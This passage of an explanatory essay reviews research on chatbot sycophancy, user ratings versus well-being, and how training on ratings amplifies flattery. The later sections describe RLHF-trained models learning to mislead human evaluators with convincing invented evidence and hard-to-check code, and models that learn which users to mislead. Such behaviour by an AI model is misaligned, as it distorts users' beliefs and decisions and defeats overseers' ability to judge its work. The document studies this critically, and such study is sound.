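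In the live chats, the agreeable chatbot's quality rating was about 9% higher than the critical one's, a smaller gap than one might expect given how differently the two behaved. It implies that users gave the critical chatbot an average of roughly 5 out of 7, even after it had spent eight rounds treating their conduct as unjustified. People evidently don't reject criticism outright. But a company that compared the two versions in an A/B test and looked only at ratings and intended reuse would still choose the one that takes the user's side.

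### Testing tone separately from agreement

A reply that takes the user's side is often also warm, so either quality could explain its higher rating. In the experiment with 804 people, Cheng and colleagues varied the two independently. They used GPT-4o to rewrite each reply in the casual, affectionate tone of a close friend while keeping its content the same. Some participants therefore read criticism in a friendly tone, while others read agreement in a machine-like one.

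Tone had no detectable effect on how right people felt, their willingness to make amends, their ratings of quality, or their intention to ask again. The researcher Cinoo Lee concluded that "it's really about what the AI tells you about your actions", according to ScienceAlert.

This result is evidence against the theory that users rate warmth and ignore content, at least for a single written reply to an imaginary problem. A friendly manner might matter more over weeks of conversation, or when the problem is the user's own. The result also means that a developer can't make flattery harmless just by making it sound more formal.

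The one difference tone made was that agreement increased trust in the adviser's integrity less when the reply was warm than when it was neutral, perhaps because friendliness and approval together seemed insincere. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana, 2026) cites other experiments in which a very friendly chatbot lost users' trust by agreeing with them too much.

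In the experiment with 801 people, AI wrote every reply, but some participants believed that a person had written theirs. They rated the reply's quality 0.64 points higher than participants who knew it came from an AI. Agreement with the participant raised the rating by 0.90 points, so changing only the supposed author had about 70% as much effect as changing the advice. Participants who knew that an AI had written the reply trusted it less, but its agreement swayed them just as much. A lower rating therefore doesn't mean that the user has discounted the advice.

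### A more accurate chatbot that users liked less

In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) included the neutral comparison that the earlier experiments lacked. They tested GPT-5.4-mini, an OpenAI model, under four conditions, which they call personas. The objective persona had to judge claims on their merits and hold its position unless the user gave a good reason to change it. The soft-sycophantic persona affirmed the user first and raised concerns gently. The hard-sycophantic persona agreed even when the user was wrong. The baseline had no special instructions, so it shows how the model normally behaves.

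The researchers first tested the personas on standard sets of questions, without human participants. In one test, a simulated user repeatedly pushed the model toward a wrong answer. The researchers then randomly assigned 200 people to discuss three policy questions, such as whether a four-day week should become standard, with one of the personas. Another 198 people used a persona to get feedback on two emails.

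| | Objective | Baseline | Soft-sycophantic | Hard-sycophantic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy under pressure | 81.9% | 59.6% | 44.7% | 8.7% |
| Satisfaction, compared with objective (five-point scale) | – | +0.64 | +0.47 | +0.52 |
| Feeling respected, compared with objective (five-point scale) | – | +0.78 | +0.71 | +0.81 |
| Discussions after which the user was less confident | 13.9% | 3.6% | 7.0% | 9.7% |
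| Average improvement in email score (out of 5) | 0.34 | 0.29 | 0.32 | 0.24 |

All four personas did about equally well on ordinary knowledge questions, where no user pushed for an answer. The instructions had changed how readily the model dropped correct answers under pressure, but not its knowledge.

People were less satisfied with the objective persona, which averaged 3.76 out of 5, than with the baseline, which averaged 4.41, and they trusted it less. Yet the two sycophantic personas did no better than the baseline, possibly because the baseline was already agreeable enough. The tests support this explanation. When a user said that she really liked a piece of work, the baseline's feedback became more positive in about 95% of the comparisons that had a clear result, compared with 65% for the objective persona. When the researchers presented the same dispute from each side in turn, the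 baseline told both parties that they were not at fault in about a quarter of cases. Sometimes neither party is at fault, but because the baseline often clears both, its verdict is poor evidence that either one is blameless.

The finding that extra flattery did not raise satisfaction is less certain than the finding that objectivity lowered it. Each study had only about 50 users per persona, so a modest difference between the baseline and the sycophantic personas could easily have gone undetected. The baseline's satisfaction score was also close to the top of the scale, which left little room for the sycophantic personas to score higher.

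The study also doesn't show that people prefer false answers. Naveed and Fain measured accuracy in the automated tests and satisfaction in the policy discussions, which had no correct answers, so no participant chose a wrong answer over a right one. The personas also differed in tone. The objective one was told to be brief, direct and sparing with praise, while the sycophantic ones were told to be warm. Naveed and Fain acknowledge that they can't separate the effects of agreement and tone. The test of tone in imagined disputes suggests that agreement mattered more, but either could explain the large gap in how respected participants felt.

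Participants became less confident after 13.9% of discussions with the objective persona, which may have benefited them if they had been too sure of themselves. But confidence also fell more often with the hard-sycophantic persona than with the baseline, and the overall differences were barely distinguishable from chance. Participants changed their opinions about equally often with every persona. By contrast, a study by Rathje and colleagues that Naveed and Fain cite found that sycophantic political conversations made people's views more extreme and more certain.

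### Whether the work got better

The email study measured how participants' writing changed, which is closer to benefit than a satisfaction rating is. Participants wrote a complaint to a shop and a letter to a property manager, asked the chatbot for feedback at least twice, and revised their drafts themselves. Those who used the objective persona added about 15 words on average, and the other groups added 7 to 9. The final emails did not differ detectably in quality between groups.

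This is weak evidence that flattery is harmless. Scores rose by only 0.3 points out of 5 on average between the first and last drafts. The confidence intervals allow for differences of up to about 0.2 points between the baseline and another persona, so one persona's users could have improved considerably more than another's without the study detecting it. Another OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, graded the emails without being told which persona had helped or whether a draft was the first or the last, which prevents some kinds of bias. But Naveed and Fain did not compare its scores with those of human graders, and grading errors would make a real difference harder to find.

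Flattery also had little chance to do harm in this task. Nearly two-thirds of the participants described their English as advanced, and a decent complaint about headphones is easy for most people to write. The researchers also told all four personas to help improve participants' writing and allowed them to point out problems, which may have made even the hard-sycophantic persona more useful.

Flattery probably does more harm when people depend on the chatbot to find their mistakes. Naveed and Fain cite *Invisible Saboteurs* (2026), in which Bo and colleagues found that sycophantic help could keep people from correcting their misconceptions in a technical task. Hearing about a mistake matters more to someone who misunderstands why her program fails than to someone with a slightly clumsy email, who can send it anyway.

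### Whether users notice flattery

Flattery is more likely to distort ratings if users don't recognise it and mark it down. Stanford University (2026) reports that participants in the experiments on personal disputes apparently couldn't tell when a chatbot was being too agreeable. They described the sycophantic chatbot as objective or fair about as often as the critical one. The models seldom told users outright that they were right. For example, when one user had lied to a girlfriend for two years about being unemployed, the reply described this as "unconventional" but said it seemed to come from a wish to understand the relationship.

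That evidence is indirect. Each participant saw only one chatbot, and the researchers inferred the failure to notice from how people described it. Someone may call a reply fair because she agrees with it, yet still suspect that the chatbot is generous to everyone. Believing that an adviser is objective does seem to matter, since agreement had a larger effect on people who thought the adviser more objective in the experiment that varied the supposed author. But Cheng and colleagues did not assign that belief at random, so it may not have caused the difference.

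A single reply may not contain enough information to show whether a model agreed with a user because of the user's stated preference. Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Detecting Harmful AI Sycophancy*, asked 17 models whether everyday choices were good or bad, and kept the topics on which a model gave the same verdict at least 80% of the time. They then asked again after stating that the user preferred the opposite. Depending on the model, the verdict switched to match the user in 5% to 56% of cases, and more capable models switched less often.

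The researchers trained programs to recognise switched verdicts from the reply alone. Given one reply with a switched verdict and one with an unchanged verdict, the best program picked out the switched one about 70% of the time on average, compared with 50% for guessing. A user faces much the same difficulty, because she doesn't see what the chatbot would have told someone with the opposite view. The test was harder than ordinary use in one respect, because the researchers had told the models not to open with remarks about the user's preference, which a person might notice.

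Some of the switches may have been reasonable. Jiang and colleagues treat every switch as sycophancy because the user supplied no new information. But whether a particular person likes a way of studying or spending money is surely relevant to whether it is good. The models switched in 39% of cases on education but only 7% on the environment. The researchers suggest that models switch when a choice seems personal, which is sometimes the right thing to do.

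Many users notice flattery, and some hate it. Noshin and colleagues searched a Reddit forum about ChatGPT for words related to sycophancy and collected 3,600 posts and about 140,000 comments from the second half of 2025. Users complained that replies that opened by praising their question wasted their time and made them trust the answer less, and one wanted to scream at the chatbot to just answer the question.

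These users had often discovered the flattery through small experiments. Some put the same request to a different chatbot. Others asked the same question with the opposite slant, or presented their own work as somebody else's. One user who relied on ChatGPT for a startup proposed deliberately bad business ideas and got supportive replies to those too. A single conversation doesn't provide these comparisons, and a person who presses thumbs-up after one reply has usually not made any.

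The study can't show how common such users are, because the researchers searched for people already discussing the problem. For the same reason, it doesn't support Jiang and colleagues' claim that users are unlikely to notice sycophancy, though they cite it as evidence. The complaints do suggest that obvious praise and subtle agreement affect ratings differently. Gushing openings are easy to spot and annoy at least some people, so ratings may limit them. A reply that takes the user's side in measured language is harder to recognise and may keep its advantage in ratings.

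Noticing flattery may not protect people from it. *How AI sycophancy shapes learner autonomy in digitalized learning* found that learners who perceived more sycophancy in their AI tutor also reported depending on it more. The sycophancy may not have caused the dependence, because learners who use a tutor most have the most opportunity to notice its habits. Both measures were also self-reported. Jiang and colleagues also cite work by Ibrahim and others in which sycophantic AI made people's interactions with other humans less satisfying over time.

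Some people want affirmation and know they are getting it. Noshin and colleagues found that forum users dealing with trauma, mental illness or isolation often sought approving replies for emotional support. For them, comfort may be the benefit, and a high rating may be accurate. But a user with health anxiety on the same forum asked ChatGPT for figures about illnesses. It supplied them without question and offered to find more, which the user said made the anxiety worse.

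## Satisfaction at the time and well-being afterwards

A user who feels reassured when she closes a chat may feel no better a week later than she did before the chat. She may follow the advice and find that it was bad, or come to rely on the chatbot so much that she talks less to her friends. She rates the chat before any of this happens, so her rating can include only a guess about it.

Her guess could be wrong in either direction. Someone who talks about a painful problem may feel low for an hour but be better off for months, and a pleasant chat may have no lasting benefit. To find out, researchers have to measure people's well-being again later.

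### Mood straight after a conversation

Chatbots do well when researchers measure users' mood right after a conversation. In *Increasing happiness through conversations with artificial intelligence* (Heffner, Qin and colleagues, 2025), 334 people each had three conversations of about five minutes with GPT-4 on topics such as gratitude, guilt or a time they felt depressed. Another 193 people wrote journal entries on the same topics. After each topic, participants rated their happiness from 0 to 100. The chatbot users were happier than the journal writers after nine of the twelve topics, and their advantage was about seven points larger for unpleasant topics than for pleasant ones.

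This comparison is weaker than a randomised trial. The researchers describe assigning topics at random, but not people to the chatbot or the journal. The chatbot users were nearly eight years older on average, and 43% were women, compared with 62% of the journal writers. The advantage remained after the researchers adjusted for age, sex, education and depression. But journal writers gave their rating after about a minute on a topic, and chatbot users after about five. Someone who has just described being hurt may feel low after one minute and better after five, regardless of who is replying.

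Heffner and colleagues also looked at the tone of what users wrote, which GPT-4 scored from 0 (very negative) to 10 (very positive). For each message, they calculated how far its tone departed from what one would expect. The expected tone was a neutral 5 for the first message, and the tone of that first message for all later ones. They then fitted this model:

happiness = constant + w₁ × (first departure) + w₂ × (average middle departure) + w₃ × (last departure)

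The estimated weights were 2.20 for the first message, 0.55 for the middle ones and 0.97 for the last, and the middle weight could be due to chance. So people's happiness after a conversation was related mainly to how they began and ended it. On unpleasant topics, the chatbot stayed more positive than the user, and the user's tone gradually moved towards the chatbot's. The researchers mention that this could distract people from working through a problem, and that training on human feedback might encourage it. They measured happiness only right after each conversation and leave open whether any improvement lasts.

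### Advice that people followed

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies the risks of AI, recruited 2,302 British adults for a trial with a later follow-up (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025, *People readily follow personal advice from AI*). Each participant chose to focus on health, careers or relationships. The researchers then randomly assigned about eight in nine participants to discuss a problem in that area with GPT-4o for 20 minutes, and the rest to discuss a hobby or interest with the same model for the same length of time. The advice chatbot had eight versions, which differed in their safety instructions, in how concrete their advice was meant to be, and in whether they had personal information about the user.

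Participants answered questionnaires before the chat, right after it, and two to three weeks later, when about 95% of them returned. The researchers combined ten measures, such as mood, anxiety, sleep and social life, into one well-being score.

Of those who had discussed a problem, 75.6% said at follow-up that they had followed the chatbot's advice. The chatbot also made suggestions to the hobby group, and 59.5% of that group said they had followed them. Even among people with the most severe problems, 62% said they had followed the advice.

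Immediately after the chat, well-being was 0.09 points lower in the advice group than in the hobby group (interval 0.03 to 0.15 lower). At follow-up, it was 0.02 points lower (interval 0.07 lower to 0.04 higher). Any lasting advantage of discussing a problem over discussing a hobby was probably tiny.

At follow-up, the institute asked people who had discussed a problem whether following the advice had made them feel better. Those who said they had followed it rated its value about one point higher, on a five-point scale, than those who hadn't, and their well-being had improved more. The hobby group shows that it would be a mistake to conclude from these results that the advice worked, though a company that had studied only the people who discussed a problem would probably do so.

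| | Discussed a problem | Discussed a hobby |
|---|---|---|
| Said they had followed the advice | 75.6% | 59.5% |
| How much higher followers rated the advice than non-followers did | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| Followers' extra gain in well-being straight after the chat | 0.05 | 0.13 |
| Followers' extra gain in well-being at follow-up | 0.11 | 0.17 |

People who followed a suggestion about a hobby were just as positive about it, so the one-point gap is not evidence that the chatbot was good at solving personal problems. Acting on almost any suggestion may help people, or those who were already motivated to change may have been more likely both to follow the advice and to feel better. Some may have said what they thought the researchers wanted to hear. The wording of the question probably contributed too, since someone who followed no advice has little reason to say that "the advice you followed" helped.

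Participants gave these ratings weeks after the chat, when many had presumably seen how the advice turned out. A delayed rating can reflect what happened after the chat, but the person giving it still has to guess what caused it to happen.

Roughly 6% to 8% of participants developed clearly worse symptoms of depression or anxiety by the follow-up. The rates were very similar in all the groups, including the hobby group. Without that comparison, the worsening could have been mistaken for an effect of taking advice from AI.

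### Change over time and differences between groups

Luettgau and colleagues write that conversations temporarily raised well-being, but also, in the trial's summary, that personal advice "temporarily reduced well-being". Both statements can be true, because the first compares people with their own earlier scores and the second compares the advice group with the hobby group. If the hobby group had gained 0.20 points and the advice group 0.11 (invented figures), both would have felt better than before the chat, but the advice group would have gained 0.09 points less. By the follow-up, scores had returned roughly to where they started.

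No group went without a chatbot, so the trial can't show whether either conversation was better than none. People may simply feel better at the end of a paid survey. Both conversations may also have done some lasting good, if participants would otherwise have become less happy over those weeks.

The result also doesn't prove that the advice was useless. A man who gets good advice about his CV has benefited even if he sleeps no better three weeks later. The participants came from the general public, had a single conversation, and self-reported whether they followed the advice. A filter removed potentially harmful replies, though the model rarely produced any.

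An app designed to improve well-being has had better results. In *AI for Proactive Mental Health*, Cachia, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested Flourish, whose chatbot asks users how they feel and suggests activities such as writing down three good things or complimenting someone. They randomly assigned 486 students at three American colleges to the app or a waiting list and surveyed them for six weeks.

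| What students reported | With the app | On the waiting list |
|---|---|---|
| Loneliness | Fell | Fell less |
| Sense of belonging on campus | Rose | Changed little |
| Resilience | Rose | Changed little |
| Mindfulness | Changed little | Fell |

Surveying only app users would have made the app seem responsible for the whole fall in their loneliness, although loneliness also fell among students without the app. It would also have hidden the app's apparent benefit for mindfulness, because users' mindfulness scores hardly changed.

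Positive mood at week six was about a third of a standard deviation higher with the app. The researchers found no effect on depression, anxiety, stress or negative mood. Every outcome was self-reported by students who knew whether they had the app, so expectation and the wish to please could explain some of the differences, most of which were small. Two of the researchers work for the company that makes Flourish, and a third holds shares in it. The researchers point out that 58% of participants mentioned better well-being when asked what using the app was like, but this is a satisfaction report and has the same weakness as the followers' ratings in the UK trial.

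The two trials don't contradict each other. The Flourish trial compared students who got nothing with users who had six weeks of exercises, many of which sent them to talk to other people. Participants in the UK trial had only one conversation, which the researchers compared with another conversation. Chatbots designed to treat illness may do more than either. Heffner and colleagues describe the first clinical trial of one based on generative AI, a chatbot called Therabot, as promising for people with clinical-level symptoms. The trial was published in 2025. Good results for a purpose-built treatment are not evidence that people who rate a general chatbot highly get the same benefit from it.

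### Three weeks of agreement

In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 1,364 Americans to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging version of GPT-4o, or to no chatbot. Those with a chatbot had twelve conversations over three weeks on topics where agreement might do harm, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep. The sycophantic version affirmed the user's views, and the neutral one presented several perspectives without taking a side.

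After each conversation, users of the sycophantic chatbot felt more understood and in a better mood than users of the other two. They also found the conversation more helpful and were more inclined to act on the advice. They felt increasingly understood over the weeks, even though the chatbot didn't remember earlier conversations. A company choosing among the three versions by any of these measures would have picked the sycophantic one.

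The three chatbots did not differ in their effect on users' emotional well-being. But users of the sycophantic chatbot were slightly less satisfied with their contact with other people, at 5.51 out of 7 compared with 5.70 among users of the neutral chatbot. They spent about as much time with other people as before, or at least as much as the neutral group did.

The researchers suggest that an endlessly understanding chatbot makes friends and family seem less understanding by comparison. Users of the neutral chatbot felt 0.56 points more understood by people than by the chatbot, while the gap for users of the sycophantic chatbot was only 0.13 points. This explanation is plausible, but the researchers didn't control how understood people felt, so the statistics can't establish that the narrower gap caused the dissatisfaction.

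The difference in satisfaction is small, and the researchers had planned that measure as exploratory, so the finding needs to be replicated. The measure is also a satisfaction rating. A woman may start to rate her friends lower because she now expects instant understanding, even though they treat her as well as ever. Whether she has lost anything then depends on how she responds, and three weeks may be too short to tell.

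In one of the team's shorter experiments, 592 people had a single conversation about a personal problem, then rated how they expected a talk with someone close to them to go. Those who had used the sycophantic chatbot expected to need slightly more effort to be understood, and felt more strongly that they had already talked about the problem enough. This hints at a possible harm, since a friend may know things the chatbot doesn't. The woman who quarrelled with her sister, for example, could lose the advice of someone who has met them both.

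Comparing an agreeable chatbot with a hostile one may overstate how much agreement affects people's judgement. Cheng and colleagues compared agreement with criticism and found large effects on how right people felt. In a further experiment with 1,099 people, Ibrahim and colleagues found that users of the sycophantic version did not blame the other person in a conflict more than users of the neutral version did.

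The team also had 500 participants each hold a short conversation with all three versions, without being told which was which, and pick the one they most wanted to continue with. Of these participants, 54.6% chose the sycophantic version, compared with the third expected from random choice. Those who chose it were especially likely to say that it understood them best, but no more likely than the others to say that it gave the most useful advice.

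These people wanted to keep talking to the chatbot that made them feel understood, and they said so. They weren't necessarily fooled, but a company would be mistaken if it treated their choice as a judgment of the advice.

### A year with companion chatbots

Companies also treat continued use as a sign of satisfaction, but a survey of Character.AI users raises doubts about that. On Character.AI, people talk to invented characters, including friends, mentors and romantic partners. For *Living with AI Companions*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,182 users and reached 439 of them again about a year later. People who had used it more intensively at the start were more likely to still be using it, and tended to use it more for companionship.

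People who were more engaged with chatbots at the second survey had slightly lower well-being, even after the researchers adjusted for their well-being a year earlier. They also spent less time with other people in person. Early use predicted later use, which was associated with lower well-being, but this indirect link was very weak, at about 0.03 standard deviations of well-being for each standard deviation of early use. The researchers detected no direct link between early use and later well-being.

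Zhang and colleagues suggest that chatbots displace human company. But they didn't assign people to use chatbots, and they measured later chatbot use, time with other people and later well-being in the same survey. Someone whose friends have moved away may feel worse and so turn to a chatbot. The survey results could look the same if chatbots draw people away from their friends, and both could be happening.

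The loss of 63% of participants adds to the uncertainty. Most of the loss occurred because about 60% of the original group were no longer active on the recruitment website. But those who returned had lower well-being at the start and used the chatbots less intensively than those who didn't. The researchers corrected for this statistically, but the correction can't remove differences they didn't measure. All the answers were self-reported, and Character.AI may have changed its product during the year.

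The survey is therefore weak evidence that companion chatbots harm people. It is better evidence against inferring that users must be benefiting because they keep coming back. If the benefit were large, the most persistent users would probably be doing better than similar people who had stopped or cut down, and they weren't.

### Regret and ratings in real conversations

Experiments can't show how often chatbots lead ordinary users into things they later regret. Anthropic's study of 1.5 million Claude conversations, *Who's in Charge?*, tried to estimate this from a week of conversations in December 2025. Sharma and colleagues call a person disempowered to the extent that her beliefs are inaccurate, her value judgements aren't really her own, or her actions don't fit her values. A transcript rarely reveals what someone truly values or what she did next. The researchers therefore mostly measured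 "disempowerment potential", meaning features of a conversation that could lead to one of these outcomes:

- The chatbot might distort her beliefs, for example by declaring that someone she has described is clearly a narcissist.
- She might leave a moral judgement to it, such as whether she is a good person.
- She might have it decide what to do, or write what she will say, in a matter that depends on her values.

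Another Claude model graded each kind from none to severe. Asking whether to send a message, as the woman in the quarrel did, would count as mild. The researchers compare this potential to a doctor's power over a patient, which is a risk even when the doctor uses it well.

Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, severe potential to distort beliefs, appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. Moderate or severe potential of any kind appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle and in under 1% of those about software. Signs that a user had actually adopted a false belief appeared in 0.048% of conversations, and signs that a user had acted against their own values appeared in 0.018%. These figures are probably underestimates, because users who regret something often have no reason to come back and tell the chatbot.

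In the separate set of more than 500,000 user-rated conversations, those with each of the three kinds of potential got more thumbs-ups than average. This isn't alarming by itself, since people may reasonably like a chatbot that writes a difficult message for them.

Among the conversations that showed signs of actual harm, those in which users regretted what they had done got poor ratings, but those in which users had adopted false beliefs got above-average ratings. Some people who had come to believe in a conspiracy ended relationships or lost money over it. A positive rating from one of them may be sincere, but it isn't evidence that the AI helped them.

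Regret is better evidence than a rating given before the consequences are known, but it isn't conclusive. The woman might regret her message the next morning because her sister is furious, and be glad of it a year later. She might also never regret a message that ended a relationship she could have saved, because she would never see the alternative.

Conversations with severe potential to distort beliefs are too rare to noticeably affect overall ratings. If every one of them changed from a thumbs-up to a thumbs-down, the overall thumbs-up rate would fall by less than a tenth of a percentage point, assuming that users rated them as often as other conversations. A company could therefore make these conversations much more or less common without seeing any change in its average.

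Finally, Sharma and colleagues tested whether a reward model, like the users, gave higher scores to disempowering replies. They wrote 360 prompts designed to elicit such replies from a chatbot, generated 32 replies to each, and had Claude classify them. They then picked the reply with the highest reward model score from increasingly large sets of candidates. If the reward model gave higher scores to disempowering replies, the picked replies should have become more disempowering as the sets grew.

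The share of disempowering replies barely changed. Anthropic had trained this reward model to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. It favoured disempowering replies less than one might expect from the thumbs-up figures, but it didn't reliably score them lower than other replies either. The prompts were artificial, and the classifier sometimes labelled apparently equivalent replies differently, so the test could have missed a modest preference.

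## What happens when a model is trained on ratings

The reward model in Anthropic's test did not noticeably favour disempowering replies, but other ratings have been less reliable for choosing answers. A company can learn something about which answers help people by reading its ratings. But once it trains a model to earn higher ratings, the model changes in whatever ways raise them, including some that help nobody. Ratings can therefore be fairly good evidence about a model's current answers but much poorer evidence about its answers after training.

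### Benefit plus appeal

A simple model shows how this happens. Suppose that the rating of an answer has two parts:

rating = benefit + appeal

Appeal is whatever makes people like an answer without helping them, such as flattery or unearned confidence. Benefit and appeal, the two parts of a rating, each follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) across answers, with an average of zero. Benefit has a standard deviation of 1. To begin with, the two are independent, so an appealing answer is no more or less likely to help than any other. A chatbot writes 100 answers to the same question, and the company keeps the one with the highest rating.

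The highest of 100 draws from a normal distribution is on average 2.51 standard deviations above the mean. A company that could pick by benefit itself would therefore gain 2.51. If it picks by rating, the average gain is

benefit of the picked answer = 2.51 / √(1 + s²)

where s is the standard deviation of appeal. If appeal varies as much as benefit, the company gains 1.77. If appeal has twice the standard deviation, it gains 1.12. The picked answer's rating in the second case averages 5.6, compared with 3.5 in the first, so the higher rating goes with the smaller benefit.

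The company still does better than if it had picked at random. Each extra point of rating brings half a point of benefit in the first case and a fifth of a point in the second, however strictly the company selects. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) describes this kind of shortfall as one of four forms of Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target.

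The result is worse when appeal comes at the cost of benefit. An answer that tells the woman she is right to send her angry message has less room to mention how her sister might take it. If r is the correlation between appeal and benefit, the formula becomes

benefit of the picked answer = 2.51 × (1 + rs) / √(1 + s² + 2rs)

| How the company picks | Standard deviation of appeal | Correlation with benefit | Benefit of the picked answer |
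|---|---|---|---|
| By benefit itself | – | – | 2.51 |
| By rating | 1 | 0 | 1.77 |
| By rating | 2 | 0 | 1.12 |
| By rating | 1 | −0.5 | 1.25 |
| By rating | 2 | −0.5 | 0.00 |
| By rating | 2 | −0.7 | −0.68 |

In the last row, users would be better off with an answer picked at random, and picking from 10,000 answers would be worse than picking from 100. The company couldn't tell this from its ratings, because the picked answers would have an average rating of 3.7, slightly higher than in the case that yields 1.77 of benefit. In this model, though, selection does harm only if appeal varies more than benefit.

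The correlation is fixed in the model, but in practice it can change during training. A sentence of sympathy may make the woman more willing to consider waiting until morning, so at first more sympathy raises both the rating and the benefit. Three paragraphs of it may make the advice hard to find. Gao and colleagues give the example of length. If longer answers are usually better in the training data, a reward model may keep giving longer answers higher scores even when the extra text adds nothing.

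### How far a company can push a reward model

To measure over-optimisation, Gao and colleagues needed far more ratings than they could afford to buy from people. They used a reward model with 6 billion parameters as a substitute and called its scores the "gold" reward. They trained smaller reward models on its preferences, then optimised a language model against the smaller ones. The smaller models' scores kept rising, while the gold reward rose and then fell. Two formulas described the gold reward well:

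picking the best of n answers: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

R is the gold reward relative to that of the starting model, and d measures how far the language model has moved from its start. d is the square root of the KL divergence, which is the average of the log probability ratio in OpenAI's InstructGPT penalty. Picking the best of 100 answers corresponds to a d of about 1.9. The researchers estimated α and β from the data. α reflects how much the early changes gain, and β reflects how quickly the gain diminishes. This β is unrelated to the one that sets the strictness of the penalty.

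If α is 1 and β is 0.25, for example, the first formula gives a peak gold reward at a distance of 2, which means picking from about 150 answers. The gold reward would return to its starting level at a distance of 4, which means picking from about 24 million. Gao and colleagues worked out this formula from picks among up to 1,000 answers, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

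Larger reward models and more preference data delayed the fall. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the reward models predicted preferences barely better than chance. The penalty for drifting from the starting model had about the same effect as stopping training earlier, although the researchers warn that this may depend on their settings.

These curves understate the problem in one respect. The gold model itself predicted human ratings, so the experiment shows the effect of a reward model's errors in predicting ratings, but not of any gap between ratings and benefit, as Gao and colleagues acknowledge. They also calculate that collecting fresh ratings during training should reduce the losses that β describes, but not those that arise because ratings partly reflect a fixed preference for appealing answers. If people like flattery, for example, they will rate it as highly in the new ratings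 as they did in the old ones.

Later work has largely confirmed the curves. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the formula for reinforcement learning also fits methods that train directly on preference data without a separate reward model. In those experiments, GPT-4's judgements served as the gold reward. Correcting for the length of answers did not eliminate over-optimisation and may have made it worse.

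The main revision concerns the amount of preference data, for which Gao and colleagues had found no clean rule. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, derive one. The best gain that a company can achieve grows roughly in proportion to

√(the smaller of log M and K)

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL divergence that the company allows. Letting the model drift further helps only until K reaches about log M, after which the company needs more data. Data helps very slowly, however. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000, the range that the researchers tested, raises the square root of log M only from 2.5 to 3.6.

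The formula fitted their results closely, although a plain logarithm did about as well for the smallest reward model. They too used a large reward model in place of human raters. Their formula therefore describes how well a company can learn what raters prefer, and a company that learned this perfectly would still be training its model on what appeals to raters rather than on what benefits users.

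### How a mild preference becomes near-certain agreement

Training can turn a modest preference among raters into something close to a rule. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out when this happens. If a model gives two kinds of reply, and every reply of one kind gets the same score, their analysis implies that

odds of agreement after training = odds before × exp(score gap / strictness)

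The score gap is how much higher the reward model scores agreement than disagreement, and strictness is that of the penalty for drifting.

Suppose that before training, half of a chatbot's replies endorse the woman's angry message and half advise her to wait, and that endorsements score 1 point higher. The reward model then predicts that raters would choose the endorsement about 73% of the time. If strictness is 1, the trained model also endorses the message 73% of the time. If strictness is 0.1, the odds of an endorsement are about 22,000 to 1, so practically every user gets one, although more than a quarter of raters preferred the advice to wait. Real training stops well short of this theoretical limit, but it shifts the replies in the same direction.

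Shapira and colleagues tested whether reward models favour replies that agree with a user's mistake. They took factual questions and added a mistaken belief, such as "I think the answer is X but I'm really not sure". They then generated 64 replies that agreed and 64 that corrected the mistake, and scored them with publicly available reward models. On roughly 30% to 40% of the prompts, the replies that agreed scored higher on average.

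They then had a language model write several replies to each prompt and kept the one with the highest score. Choosing from more replies led to more sycophancy on the prompts where agreement had scored higher, and less on the others. Optimising for predicted ratings therefore made the replies more honest on most of these questions. But after full reinforcement learning, the model was more sycophantic overall than before.

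The prompts had factual answers, and the researchers instructed a model to write the agreeing and correcting replies. A reward model could prefer the agreeing reply at a quite different rate for prompts about quarrels or business plans, where it is less likely to identify a good correction.

### Approval without correctness

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) provides the strongest evidence that training on ratings can mislead people, because real people judged the answers. The researchers trained one model to answer questions about long passages and another to write programs. They recruited 35 experienced readers and 10 students with programming experience to judge answers to 250 questions on each task, without telling them whether an answer came from the model before or after RLHF. Readers had three minutes per question and programmers had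 ten, and both earned more for correct judgements.

For the reading task, the researchers tried one reward model that predicted how careful readers had judged similar arguments and another that predicted votes on Chatbot Arena, a public website where people compare two models' answers. For programming, they simulated the human rating because they had too few real ones. They rewarded a program if it passed the two simplest tests, which is similar to how their evaluators checked programs in a pilot study.

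| | Reading, careful readers' judgements | Reading, Chatbot Arena votes | Programming, simulated rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in approval, in percentage points | 6.0 | 9.4 | 14.3 |
| Wrong answers that evaluators accepted, before RLHF | 41.0% | 46.7% | 29.6% |
| Wrong answers that evaluators accepted, after RLHF | 65.1% | 70.2% | 47.9% |
| Evaluators' errors, before RLHF | 42.9% | 40.8% | 31.3% |
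| Evaluators' errors, after RLHF | 58.5% | 48.2% | 45.7% |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three cases. Readers chose between two possible answers, so an error rate of 58.5% is worse than random guessing.

Evaluators judging programs spent slightly longer on the trained model's work and wrote slightly more tests, so they hadn't become careless. But the trained model's wrong programs often passed all of those tests. They were also harder to read, so evaluators couldn't easily find the mistake by following the code. On the reading task, the trained model's arguments for wrong answers contained more convincing invented evidence and fewer contradictions.

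Wen and colleagues also trained models with correctness itself as the reward. Those models did become more accurate, and they misled evaluators far less often when they were wrong. So the imperfect reward, rather than reinforcement learning in general, seems to have caused the problem.

The models were small and are now old, and the passages were too long to read carefully in three minutes. With more time, the evaluators would presumably have caught more mistakes. But few chatbot users spend even three minutes checking an answer, and they aren't paid a bonus for judging it correctly. The evaluators were also judging whether answers were correct, not whether they liked them, so an answer appealed to them by sounding right. This can raise ratings even from people who dislike flattery.

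### Users whose feedback is easy to exploit

A model trained on its users' ratings can also learn which users to mislead. Williams and colleagues showed this by repeatedly training Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an openly available model from Meta, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from other language models playing the users.

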